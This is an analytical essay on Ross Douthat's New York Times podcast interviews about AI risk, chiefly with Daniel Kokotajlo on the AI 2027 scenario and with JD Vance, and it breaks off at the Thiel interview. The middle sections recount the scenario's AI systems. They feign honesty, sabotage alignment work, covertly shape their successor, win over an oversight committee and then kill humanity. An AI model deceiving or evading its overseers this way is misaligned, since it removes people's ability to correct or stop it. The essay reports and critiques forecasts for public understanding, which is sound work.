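# Ross Douthat's New York Times interviews and columns on AI risk, 2025 to 2026

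## Douthat, his audience and the American right's division over AI in early 2025

Ross Douthat is an American conservative writer and a Catholic. He wrote an opinion column for The New York Times from April 2009 until the summer of 2026, when he left for the CBS programme "60 Minutes". In April 2025 he began hosting "Interesting Times", a weekly interview podcast for the Times. Over the following year he asked on the podcast and in his column whether artificial intelligence threatens humanity. His guests on the subject included an AI forecaster, the vice president of the United States, a leading technology investor, a Christian critic of technology and the head of an AI company.

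A few terms recur in those conversations. Existential risk is the possibility that AI ends humanity or permanently takes away people's control over their future. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, and superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Misalignment is a gap between the goals developers intended an AI system to have and the goals it pursues. Much of the case for existential risk depends on misalignment, because a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would pursue them very competently, and people might not be able to stop it.

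### Stagnation, religion and strange ideas

Douthat grew up in New Haven, Connecticut, in a family of committed Democrats who left the Episcopal Church for Pentecostalism and then, when he was 17, became Catholic. He described this childhood to the economist Tyler Cowen before an audience in January 2018, in *Ross Douthat on Narrative and Religion* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018). His mother was ill, and her search for a cure took the family to healing services and to health-food shops with New Age bookstores attached. Douthat remembered plenty of nonsense there, but also things he still thinks are true, and he concluded that expert consensus misses some of what is real. He rejected the anti-vaccine movement as wrong and dangerous, but added that something like it would one day turn out to be correct. A person with that outlook will at least listen to a forecaster who expects machines to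 surpass human intelligence within a few years.

His best-known argument, however, is that rich countries have stagnated. In "The Decadent Society" (2020), he argues that growth and invention have slowed, birth rates have fallen, political institutions are stuck, and the culture mostly repeats itself. He thinks these societies are comfortable enough to go on like this for a long time. If he is right, a real technological breakthrough is an obvious way out, and AI is the leading candidate. But part of the evidence for stagnation is that past revolutions delivered less than enthusiasts promised, which gives him reason to ask why forecasts about AI should be different.

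Two years before the book came out, Douthat told Cowen that Western civilization is decadent but that "decadence has virtues", among them the absence of civil wars like those then going on in the Middle East. So an escape from stagnation is not necessarily good, since it can come through catastrophe.

The stagnation thesis should count somewhat against AI forecasts, but probably not a great deal. A few slow decades are a reason to start out sceptical of any claimed revolution, but they are weak evidence of whether a particular technology works. One can only judge that by looking at what the systems do and how fast they are improving.

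In "Believe", published in early 2025, Douthat argues that religious belief is reasonable. He bases his case partly on the order of the universe, the persistence of supernatural experience, and consciousness, which he thinks materialists have not satisfactorily explained. His view of consciousness affects how he hears claims about AI, because if nobody knows how a brain comes to have a mind, he has grounds to doubt that engineers will produce one by adding computing power.

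### What he said about AI before the podcast

He had made a version of this point in 2018, when Cowen asked how AI would change our understanding of religion. Douthat was "very skeptical" that successive doublings of computing power would lead to consciousness by accident. He thought it would take a remarkable breakthrough, from which theologians would learn something new about the mind's place in the cosmos. He may well be right, but this doesn't bear much on existential risk. The argument from misalignment requires a system that plans and acts well in pursuit of a goal, and such a system could be dangerous with or without inner experience.

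His political instincts in 2018 were closer to the later debate over AI. Asked about gene editing, he said that Americans have a deep aversion to political control over technology, and that the challenge of the next 100 to 500 years is to get better at exercising that control and to prevent "actual nightmare scenarios". At the time, he worried most about children's use of screens.

In this setting, he brought up the Butlerian Jihad, a phrase he would return to in 2025. It comes from "Dune", Frank Herbert's 1965 science fiction novel. In the novel's distant past, humans rose up against thinking machines and destroyed them, and their descendants still live under a commandment against making a machine in the likeness of a human mind. Mentats, people with superhumanly trained intellects, do the work of computers. One character explains the revolt by saying that people had handed their thinking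 over to machines in the hope of becoming free, and that other people with machines then enslaved them. The story therefore contains a fear of the machines' owners as well as of the machines.

Douthat first used the phrase as a joke, in an answer about the child tax credit. An audience member then asked what form the jihad should take and whether he would lead it. He wasn't sure whether Herbert's rebels had fought AI in particular or computers in general, and he called his own short-term version "much more limited and boring". He said adults should keep screens away from young children, at school and at home, up to an age he was willing to debate. He hinted at further steps but declined to name them in case someone quoted him out of context. His answer shows that he was willing to have the public refuse a technology, or at least ration it, well before chatbots made that a subject of public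 debate, though he wasn't taking a position on AI risk.

Douthat spoke to Cowen again on January 16, 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Ross Douthat on Why Religion Makes More Sense Than You Think* (2025), and explained why he was serialising a fantasy novel online. He did not "fully believe" that AI would be capable of human-level creative writing, but he wanted his novel out first on the off chance that it would be. In that case, he expected a flood of art with no human consciousness behind it. He held that art made by a conscious person is inherently better, whatever later generations may think.

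The same conversation contains his most direct statement on AI doom before the podcast. Cowen asked about the investor Peter Thiel's fascination with the Antichrist, the deceiver and false ruler in Christian teaching about the end of the world. Douthat's working definition was comprehensive global rule by a single power dedicated to a false view of reality. He said this century had so far produced only brief episodes of anything like it. His examples were Barack Obama's worldwide popularity in 2008 and the alliance of large technology companies with "woke" ideology, both of which had soon met opposition. He said a "maximalist doomer view" of AI was in effect a theory of the Antichrist, but it concerned a power "not in evidence" in 2025, and he worried about the Antichrist less than he once had.

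The comparison is good, but the reassurance he drew from it is weaker. Obama and the technology companies faced rivals of roughly comparable strength. People fear superintelligence because it might have no such rivals, so the collapse of earlier would-be hegemons is little evidence of what would happen once it existed. His stronger argument was the lack of evidence, which can change quickly. By May he was interviewing Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario forecast AI 2027.

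Douthat also discussed the simulation hypothesis, the idea that an advanced civilization is running our world on its computers. He said that anyone who believed this should try to work out what the simulators want and whether they have our interests at heart, and if they do, should be "bringing yourself into alignment" with them. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a powerful mind conform to human purposes, but Douthat, thinking as a religious believer, applied it to how humans should behave towards a power above them.

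AI was not yet central to his thinking, though. Discussing his plans on Conversations with Tyler, he described a possible project on the present as a "bottleneck", in which internet culture and falling birth rates kill off institutions and perhaps entire countries, while others survive and shape the world that follows.

### Andreessen and Bannon

Four days after that conversation, Donald Trump began his second term, and the heads of several of the largest technology companies stood behind him at the inauguration. His coalition now contained two groups with opposed views of those companies. The tech right is made up of technology investors and executives who backed Trump and favour fast AI development. The populist right is made up of Trump supporters who distrust large technology companies and fear what AI will do to workers and families. That month Douthat interviewed a leading figure from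 each group on "Matter of Opinion", the Times podcast he appeared on before "Interesting Times".

Marc Andreessen, the tech right's representative, co-founded the browser company Netscape in the 1990s and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He had supported Democrats for years. He told Douthat about what he called "the Deal", which Transnational Institute's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* describes as an alliance between technology executives and a Democratic Party whose leaders championed their industry. He gave a similar history to the Hoover Institution, recalling that he arrived from the Midwest and became "a full blown Californian". Benton Institute's *Two titans explain why Silicon Valley veered right* reports that Andreessen blamed the end of the alliance on the progressive norms that spread through American institutions from Obama's second term onwards and on the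 Biden administration's hostility to the industry.

The AI part of Andreessen's grievance was about political control. In December 2024 he had argued, in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, that AI censorship is "a million times more dangerous" than censorship on social media. The comparison makes some sense if people come to get most of their information through AI models, since whoever limits the answers then shapes what everyone reads. His fear was about the people who govern AI, which is a different problem from a misaligned system that would escape both its governors and its owners.

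Steve Bannon, Trump's former White House chief strategist, hosted the daily political show "WarRoom". Three days before the inauguration, he gave NPR's Steve Inskeep (2025) an interview, *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*, whose headline contrasted his confidence with the presence of billionaires around the president. Douthat spoke to Bannon after the Andreessen interview, and Andreessen was one of the topics they discussed. According to Raw Story's *'Disgusting and revolting'*, Bannon attacked Andreessen, Elon Musk and the other "oligarchs" of the tech right who had embraced Trump's movement.

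Bannon set out his view of AI itself in *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, published in The Harvard Salient, the conservative student paper that Douthat had once edited. He spoke of a "convergence to a singularity", a point at which several technologies accelerate together, and listed AGI alongside robotics, gene splicing, quantum computing and advanced chip design. The inclusion of gene splicing suggests that Bannon objects partly to transhumanism, the aim of using technology to move beyond the limits of human bodies and minds. A secular populist and a traditional Christian can easily agree on that objection. But Bannon does not want his side to give up digital tools. He credited Facebook with helping Trump in 2016 and said that a political movement has to understand the algorithms, however hard that is to admit.

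Andreessen expected AI to do great good and wanted the government to leave it alone, while Bannon distrusted both the technology and the people building it. They were not really arguing over one forecast. Whether an AI system might escape human control was a separate question, and a person could agree with either man on the rest and still worry about it.

### The failed alliance

For a few months in 2025, some conservatives hoped to hold the coalition together. John Ehrett's essay *The Tech–Trad Alliance* (The New Atlantis, 2026) recounts the attempt and its failure. In February 2025, Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen's firm, gave a talk in Washington proposing an alliance between technology and the family. She argued that technology could make it easier to work from home, lower the cost of education and spread pro-social content online. Ehrett treats the Department of Government Efficiency,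 Trump's project to shrink the federal bureaucracy using people with technology skills, as the most ambitious expression of the same hope.

In his view, the alliance was dead within the year. By his account, the technology industry got what it wanted, while social conservatives saw wider access to abortion pills, more online gambling and a new eugenics in Silicon Valley. He calls the break inevitable because the two sides held conflicting views of what a human person is. They could ignore that difference in many disputes over technology, but the push to develop AI as fast as possible exposed it.

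Ehrett writes as a disappointed social conservative, and "inevitable" is a strong word for the breakup of a coalition that lasted about a year. Different policy choices might have kept it together for longer. His claim that AI made the quarrel hard to avoid is better supported, including by events later in 2025. *Excerpts on AI*, a collection on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a report from that year's National Conservatism Conference, where hostility to AI was strong enough that one speaker proposed working with labour unions. Bannon compared AI's dangers to "a bottomless pit" in his closing remarks there. But Bannon's attacks in January suggest that an important part of the populist right never joined the alliance whose end Ehrett describes.

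### Who was listening

The Times launched "Interesting Times" in April 2025 as a podcast about the ideas and personalities of the Trump administration and the "new world order" taking shape around it. In January, Douthat had told Cowen that he greatly preferred reading to listening, and that he read the transcripts of Cowen's podcast instead of playing it, but that he was trying to accept a more oral culture. AI was a natural subject for the new podcast because the people building it and some of its angriest opponents now belonged to the same governing coalition.

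The podcast's audience, however, very likely leaned Democratic. In a Pew Research Center survey in late 2019, 91 percent of Americans who named the Times as their main source of political news were Democrats or leaned towards the party. That figure is only a rough guide, because it is several years old and a podcast can reach people who never read the newspaper, but these differences are very unlikely to reverse so large a majority.

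The Times hired Douthat in 2009 to replace Bill Kristol as a conservative voice on a mostly liberal page, and people often describe him as someone who explains Trumpism to liberals. He described the job in similar terms in 2018, when he told Conversations with Tyler that friends outside journalism kept writing to ask him what was really going on, and that he felt some obligation to calm people who were close to panic. He admitted that his credibility had suffered because he had assured the same friends that Trump would not win the nomination.

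The later use of the January interviews also supports this. Raw Story, a progressive news site, wrote up Bannon's attack on the oligarchs, and the Transnational Institute, a left-wing research organisation, drew on Andreessen's account of the Deal. Both used Douthat as a source on what the right was thinking. Conservatives who wanted Bannon's opinion of AI could get it from his own show, "WarRoom".

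## The May 2025 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo trained as a philosopher and became known as a forecaster. In August 2021 he published a blog post about the next five years of AI. He got many things wrong, but more than a year before ChatGPT he predicted chain-of-thought (models that write out their reasoning in steps), sweeping controls on exports of AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him a year later, which limited what he could say in public, and he broke with the company in mid-2024. He had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI became more powerful. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left, which put millions of dollars in equity at risk. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts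 the future of AI.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* on April 3, 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. The authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and called the result a best guess, not a recommendation. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI when they published, but that their median dates were somewhat later. They therefore thought, even then, that AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027.

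Six weeks after AI 2027 was published, Douthat (2025) went through the scenario with Kokotajlo in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* and then tried to find its weak points. Douthat said that reading it had given him about two hours of dark thoughts before his attention turned to tariffs, the new pope and his children. Kokotajlo said the scenario still gave him nightmares.

### The scenario step by step

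The story starts with AI agents, which Kokotajlo compared to remote workers. An agent given a task browses the web, writes and runs code, and returns the result. In early 2027 the agents become good enough to replace software engineers, and AI research speeds up because AI is writing the code. The company then automates the rest of the research, which speeds it up again. Kokotajlo thought it could take a year or less to get from systems much like those of 2025 to superintelligence.

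Before going through any of this, Kokotajlo said that the future is very hard to predict and that his estimate had already moved later. He now guessed it would "probably be more like 2028", a delay that Douthat welcomed.

Douthat asked how a society could get richer while its people lost their jobs. Kokotajlo answered that businesses would become more productive and prices would fall. In earlier waves of automation, displaced workers found new kinds of work, but Kokotajlo argued that AGI could do the new jobs too. He expected people to protest, and companies and governments to buy them off with handouts.

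In the scenario, governments allow all this because of China. Kokotajlo thought that if one country kept its superintelligence confined while the other used it in factories and the armed forces, the second would have complete technological dominance after a year or so, perhaps including a way to shoot down its rival's nuclear missiles. Douthat compared the result to the darkest days of the Cold War, when each side feared a first strike.

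Meanwhile, the people in charge don't know what goals their AI systems have. Kokotajlo said a model's goals emerge from training, roughly as they do in people, and developers don't write them in a line of code. He gave the example of a call centre worker who seems to want to solve the customer's problem but may have other priorities because of how he is paid. In the scenario, OpenBrain grades its AIs on how impressive their research is and adds some honesty training, but it can only penalise the lies it catches. The AIs therefore learn to produce good results and to look honest.

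On the podcast, Kokotajlo put the turning point in the third quarter of 2027, when some researchers find signs of deception and the company has to choose between an easy fix and a thorough one. *AI 2027* gives a more detailed account that runs slightly later. In September, an older model called Agent-3 discovers that its successor, Agent-4, does better at some alignment tasks when random noise disrupts its workings, as though it had been quietly sabotaging them. In October, a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to The New York Times. A joint committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem.

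After the easy fix, each new system is better at hiding its aims, and officials hand the AIs more of the economy and the military. The AIs keep pretending until they have enough hard power to stop. By then humans are in the way of their expansion, "and then they kill all the people". After the thorough fix, the AIs stay loyal to the companies and governments that run them, goods become extremely cheap, and almost nobody has a job.

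### Whether a slower rollout would help

Douthat said he was most sceptical about the timeline because he had written about zoning in American politics. He argued that a superintelligence might design the perfect robot plumber in a data centre, but someone would still need land for the factory and a supply chain. He would bet on five to ten years between the design and large numbers of factories.

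Kokotajlo found that reasonable but expected it to go much faster. He asked Douthat to imagine a president whose superintelligences promise to transform the economy in one year if he cuts the red tape, or in ten if he doesn't, while China races ahead. In the scenario, both governments create special economic zones with no red tape. He also said the United States turned car factories into bomber factories within a couple of years during the Second World War, and guessed that superintelligence could make a similar conversion in perhaps six months.

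The special zones are a decent answer on zoning but a weaker one on supply chains, because digging mines and shipping machinery take time even when a government waives its rules. Douthat's estimate of five to ten years seems at least as plausible as Kokotajlo's estimate of one year.

Douthat also doubted that customers would want the robots, since people might keep a human plumber if a robot were only slightly better. He conceded that the best AI models might already beat a human research assistant in some respects, but said he would keep hiring a human because he is stubborn. Kokotajlo replied only that this was hard to predict and that we would find out. Douthat's point is a good argument about employment but a much weaker argument against an AI takeover, because a company automating its own research doesn't need to persuade customers, and an army in an arms race won't buy an inferior weapon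 just because humans designed it.

Kokotajlo said it would not matter much politically if the transformation took five years instead of one, because the White House, the companies and the superintelligences would be in coalition throughout, with the superintelligences "saying all the right things". He allowed that five years was better than one, but asked, "how would you turn the situation around?"

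The order of events in AI 2027 supports his point. In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of keeping control, and the robot factories come in 2028. Zoning boards and stubborn customers could delay the factories, but by then the officials who might shut the system down already trust it.

Kokotajlo's answer depends on the deception going undetected for those five years. Researchers might invent better tests, or someone might notice a system slip up. Earlier in the conversation, Kokotajlo had said that the clumsy lying of 2025 was good news because it gave companies a couple of years to find a lasting fix. Delay is therefore much more useful while AI systems are still weak enough to catch than after they can hide things better than people can find them. The obstacles Douthat listed would mostly slow things down after that point.

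### Doubts about what AI can do

Douthat hoped that hallucinations, the false statements that AI models make up, might be a real limit. The Times had reported that some of the newest models were better at mathematics or physics but hallucinated more, which suggested trade-offs on the way to superintelligence. Kokotajlo said that most hallucinations are just mistakes and that he called something a lie only when there was evidence that the model knew it was false. He agreed that there would be obstacles and was most interested in reward hacking, in which a system learns to get a good grade instead of doing what its developers wanted. A trade-off in one generation of models was weak evidence of a limit, and AI progress since then has not shown one.

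Douthat pressed harder on consciousness, a question he later put to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He complained that AI researchers say consciousness doesn't matter, because a program can pursue a goal without it, but then talk as if the machines were conscious. He thought it might matter in practice. An AI that could reflect on its own thinking might catch its own errors, and an AI with a view of its "cosmic destiny" seemed to him more likely to wipe out humanity than one doing research for its own sake.

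Kokotajlo said that future systems will certainly behave as if they are conscious, but that whether they have real experience is controversial among philosophers. He argued that if consciousness is what allows a mind to reflect on its mistakes, training will produce it, because no system can get very good at difficult tasks without such reflection. Nobody has to understand how consciousness works for this to happen, since companies train these systems rather than design them part by part.

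This reply is strong because if consciousness affects what a system can do, training for ability will tend to produce consciousness or something that has the same effects. A religious believer could still hold that minds do things no training can reproduce, and Douthat leans that way in "Believe", but that view implies that AI should stall at tasks requiring self-correction, and it has not. The scenario also does not need a machine with a sense of destiny. Agent-4 likes succeeding at tasks and regards everything else as an annoying constraint, which is close to the research for research's sake that Douthat found less threatening.

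Douthat's best technical objection was that intelligence may not convert into power. An AI that sells Coca-Cola slightly better than the average advertising agency is impressive, he said, but it could not control a democracy. Kokotajlo completely agreed that one has to go case by case, then turned to the wartime factories, an example about production, although Douthat had asked about persuasion.

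AI 2027 itself has a better example of AI persuasion. In the scenario, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 then has to reassure a committee that already wants to go ahead and fears China, rather than win over an electorate. AI 2027 notes that this isn't particularly difficult.

The military claims are weaker. Kokotajlo said that anyone who doubted an army of superintelligences could undermine nuclear deterrence within a year was sticking their head in the sand. AI 2027 suggests, among other things, perhaps a few thousand undersea drones to find and follow enemy submarines. Finding submarines is a physical problem, and nobody knows how far intelligence alone would solve it. Douthat had called the fear of a first strike reasonable earlier in the interview, and he didn't return to it when he raised the limits of intelligence, though those limits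 most obviously applied there.

### Regulation, priests and children

Douthat knew more about politics than his guest. He said that people are really bad at regulating against problems they have not yet experienced in some profound way, however many papers experts write. He admitted that it sounded sinister, but suggested that anyone who wanted limits on AI should perhaps root for an accident in which a system in charge of some safety protocol makes a mistake and people die.

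Kokotajlo hesitated to hope for deaths, but he agreed that humanity regulates much better after harsh experience. He said this was why the situation was so frightening, since after an AI takeover it would be too late to learn from it. Smaller failures, such as a chatbot lying about a link, help scientists but will not persuade a government to act.

If Douthat was right, the forecast is more likely to come true, because the bad ending requires governments to fail to act in time and he was explaining why they would fail. In the scenario, even a front-page leak and a public backlash only get the government seats on a committee, and the race continues. Vice President JD Vance had read the scenario by the time Douthat interviewed him later that month.

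Douthat was nearly as gloomy about the good ending. He thought it "pretty incompatible with representative democracy", because power would pass to the few people who deal directly with the machines, a "priestly" caste in partnership with a small number of politicians in Washington. Kokotajlo said it was a bit worse than that, because power would belong to whoever owned the AIs, which at present means a company's chief executive, until the executive branch forced its way in. He described an "intelligence curse", similar to the resource curse of oil states. Even dictators treat their people somewhat well because they depend on them for wealth and soldiers, and AI could end that dependence. But he did not think dictatorship was inevitable. The United States has an army that does not rule it, and he thought Congress and the public could have similar checks on AI.

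A liberal could have asked most of these questions, but the word "priestly" is more characteristic of Douthat. Someone who takes religion seriously and grew up suspicious of expert consensus will readily notice when experts start to act as interpreters for a higher intelligence.

Douthat's religious concerns were clearer when he asked what the people building AI hope for. He brought up "The Merge", a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, imagined humans joining with machines. Kokotajlo said this transhumanist idea was not especially common in the industry, and that far more people expected AIs to run everything while humans sat back and drank margaritas. Douthat also had the sense that some technologists consider it "speciesist" to care too much about the survival of the human race, and would accept human extinction if a superintelligence went on to colonise the galaxy.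 Kokotajlo confirmed that some people think that. This matters for existential risk because most safety research assumes that developers want humanity to survive, and better methods of controlling AI don't help if a developer doesn't mind humanity being replaced.

Douthat ended by asking what people would be for in a world without necessary work, and what Kokotajlo would raise his children to do. Kokotajlo cautioned that he had not thought about this nearly as much as the rest. He said he would want them to be good, wise and virtuous, because those qualities are good in themselves and not just useful for getting jobs. He then asked Douthat what the purpose of humanity is now.

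Douthat said he had a religious answer but would save it for another conversation. He offered "Star Trek" instead, though he said that as a political conservative he had disagreements with it. It shows people who have conquered scarcity, keep some mastery over their technology and go exploring. Kokotajlo liked the idea of expanding into space but said that the AIs would be doing it, and that humans would only mess things up if they tried to do it themselves.

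Oddly, Kokotajlo, who is secular, gave the answer that a Catholic moralist might have given, while Douthat, who is Catholic, cited "Star Trek". The series suits Douthat, who wrote "The Decadent Society" and wants an escape from stagnation, and it is a tactful choice for an audience that mostly doesn't share his faith or his politics. But he didn't give the answer he actually believes to the hardest question of the interview. He ended by promising to see Kokotajlo on the front lines of the Butlerian Jihad.

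### Douthat's case for taking the forecast seriously

The next day, in the Times newsletter *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?*, Douthat (2025) said he was not moving his family to an Alaskan bunker but gave three reasons to take the forecast seriously. First, AI had repeatedly exceeded expectations, and aggressive predictions, including Kokotajlo's from 2021, had tended to be better guides than cautious ones. Second, even slower progress would bring milder versions of the same troubles, with people feeling obsolete and some chance of a great disaster. Third, many of the rich and powerful people running the AI industry shared these radical visions, so the visions mattered even if they were deluded.

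The industry's beliefs are a reason to pay attention, but they are only weak evidence that the forecast is right, since founders often overrate what they are building. Kokotajlo's track record is better evidence, though one good forecast from 2021 could be partly luck. The point about slower progress is the strongest because it doesn't depend on his dates. Douthat's view also changed a lot between January, when he described the power that AI doomers feared as "not in evidence", and May, when he told readers to be open to "high strangeness, sudden rupture and existential risk".

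### The forecast since then

Kokotajlo moved his forecasts later over the rest of 2025. In September he said in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, that AGI could arrive by 2029. By the end of the year, his median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029, more than two years later than in the AI 2027 scenario. He defines that milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

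*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median forward again, to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than the forecasters expected. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) first estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to about 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. In the same update, the forecasters acknowledged that they had clearly been wrong about China, whose government had not, as far as they could tell, merged the country's AI projects and prioritized acquiring computing power. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had found the scenario far-fetched in 2025 and expected slower progress, judged a year later that many of the scenario's specific predictions were "scarily close"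 to reality.

In November 2026 the forecasters calculated that reality was five months ahead of AI 2027 on one important measure, how much AI was speeding up AI research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They used an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it relied on most. All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown.

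In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI causing a runaway acceleration of AI research over the next three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not. Still, Douthat's advice to trust the aggressive forecasts over the cautious ones has held up well on the speed of progress. But faster research is not evidence of whether a superintelligence would deceive its makers for years, and extinction in the AI 2027 scenario depends on that deception.

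Kokotajlo has since turned from forecasting to proposing a plan. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), and it is called Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Under it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and humanity makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

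Plan A puts the delay before superintelligence, while people can still catch a deceptive system. Kokotajlo's answer to Douthat implies that a delay would do the most good at that stage. The plan also requires two rival governments to restrain themselves before a catastrophe forces them to. Douthat told Kokotajlo in 2025 that political systems don't do that, and Plan A needs to overcome this objection more than any of his others.

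## Questions to JD Vance and Peter Thiel, May and June 2025

Douthat's next guest after Kokotajlo was Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic convert who was in Rome to lead the American delegation to Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass. They talked at the US Embassy to the Vatican the day after the Mass, once Vance had met the pope. The New York Times released the interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, on May 21, 2025. It lasts 66 minutes, and about a tenth of it, near the end, is about AI. Most of the rest covers immigration, the courts and trade.

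Douthat brought up AI with Vance through the new pope's choice of name. Leo XIII had worked out a Catholic response to the industrial era, and Leo XIV had said he was thinking about one for the age of AI. Douthat then asked Vance how likely it was that AI would bring a profound economic revolution while the administration was in office. He added that his last guest had been making prophecies of doom, and asked how much Vance worried about the downsides, "not even on the apocalyptic scale, but on the cultural scale", which allowed Vance to answer without discussing existential risk.

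### Jobs and loneliness

Vance was fairly relaxed about AI's effect on jobs. He said new technology disrupts some jobs but more often makes workers more productive than replaces them. His standard example was the 1970s prediction that cash machines would put bank tellers out of work. He said there are more tellers now than when the machines arrived, though they do somewhat different work. He hoped for something similar with truck drivers, who might sleep more, earn more and spend their time on the last mile of a delivery instead of staring at a highway for 13 hours.

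Douthat pointed out that this was a prediction of slow change by the standards of other forecasts at the time. Vance agreed but didn't say why he expected change to be slow, and his optimism depends on it. Kokotajlo had argued on the same podcast a week earlier that AGI could also do whatever new jobs appeared. The cash machine isn't a counterexample, because it took over only one part of a teller's job. The number of American tellers has also fallen considerably since about 2010 as customers moved to online banking, which weakens the example further.

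Earlier in the interview, Vance had called the market a tool and said that politics should help people live a good life, which includes dignified work at a wage that can support a family. He credited this view to Catholic social teaching. By these principles, the government would seem obliged to step in if AI threw millions out of work. Thirteen months later, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his views might translate into policy. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told the magazine that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the labour force.

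Vance was more worried about "pretty much everything non-economic". He said young men and women were dating less, and so marrying less and starting fewer families, and he blamed technology for part of it. He had raised the subject with the pope that day. He thought AI's effect on relationships could be "profoundly dark and negative", because millions of teenagers might grow attached to chatbots built to give them a dopamine rush and keep them talking. They might then come to see another person's own wants and needs as a defect. He valued marriage partly because two people have to work things out together.

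This fear is reasonable and doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence, but it concerns a different problem from misalignment. A chatbot that hooks a lonely teenager may be doing what the company wanted, so better methods of controlling AI would not help. Vance came closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers when he said that people could wake up "very soon" in a world with no cybersecurity, where bank accounts were no longer safe.

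Vance then said that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", evidently meaning AI 2027, but hadn't listened to the episode. Douthat told him that if he had read the paper, he had got the gist. He didn't ask whether Vance found its scenario of AI killing everyone plausible, though that was the obvious question for a sitting vice president who had read it.

### Could the United States pause?

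Douthat's one question to Vance about losing control of AI was whether the US government would be capable of pausing if AI seemed to be getting out of hand. He again set aside "the ultimate Skynet scenario". Vance said he didn't know. If America paused and China did not, he said, Americans might be "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

In February 2025 Vance had told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. In his May answer he conceded that AI might get out of control and that stopping might be the right response, and he doubted only whether his government could do it. This was modest encouragement for anyone who hoped that AI 2027 would reach the White House, but Vance made no commitments. He didn't say what evidence would justify a pause, or whether Washington would ask Beijing to join one.

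Vance's argument also has a gap, because Douthat had asked about AI that nobody could control and Vance replied with a fear of AI under Chinese control. If American engineers can't control such a system, Chinese engineers probably can't either, so the Chinese government has as much reason to stop as the American one. Racing makes sense for a country that expects to control what it builds, but if neither could, both do better by stopping, provided each can check that the other has stopped.

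Vance's worry is still partly justified. If the United States paused alone and Chinese companies went on to build the same system, the danger would remain, and Beijing might well underestimate the risk. A one-sided pause would therefore only delay the danger at best. This supports seeking an agreement with China much more strongly than it supports treating China's choice as fixed.

Douthat didn't press Vance. He had introduced the pause as his "last question on this" and had brought up the arms race himself before Vance could, and he then moved straight on to Times readers who had voted for Trump and regretted it. He had been far more persistent on deportations, returning several times to the risk of sending innocent people to a prison in El Salvador. He had even proposed that when a pope objects to a policy, a Catholic politician should treat it as a "zone of temptation" and take perhaps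 10 percent more moral care. An arms race in a technology that worried the new pope seems a natural case for this rule, but Douthat applied it only to immigration and trade.

Douthat returned to the subject of China a year later in Interesting Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), released while Trump and Xi Jinping were meeting in Beijing. His guest, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, said it was hard to call the situation a race because the two countries have very different goals for AI. If Chan is right, a pause would harm the United States less than Vance feared, though China might still pursue superintelligence if it came within reach.

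Vance ended the discussion of AI by saying that "the American government is not equipped to provide moral leadership" through the changes AI would bring, at least not on a full scale, but that the Church was. He said that providing it was one of the most positive things Pope Leo could do for the world, and that he prayed for it. This didn't answer the question about a pause, because the Church can teach people how to live with chatbots but can't inspect a data centre or verify a treaty.

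Vance later described a narrower role for the Vatican. PBS reported that during a 2026 quarrel between Trump and the pope, he told Fox News it would be best for the Vatican to "stick to matters of morality" and leave public policy to the president. He remained uneasy about AI, and his unease became more religious. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) covers his remarks to a Christian podcaster who had asked him about the end times. Axios noted the contrast between these remarks and the administration's promotion of deregulation and data centres.

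### Thiel on stagnation and the human race

Vance had complained to Douthat that American regulation rewards software, "the world of bits", and punishes anyone who makes things in "the world of atoms", a distinction he credited to Tyler Cowen and Peter Thiel. Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data analysis company Palantir, once employed Vance at an investment firm, and spent about $15 million supporting his 2022 Senate campaign. Thiel was Douthat's guest on June 26, 2025.

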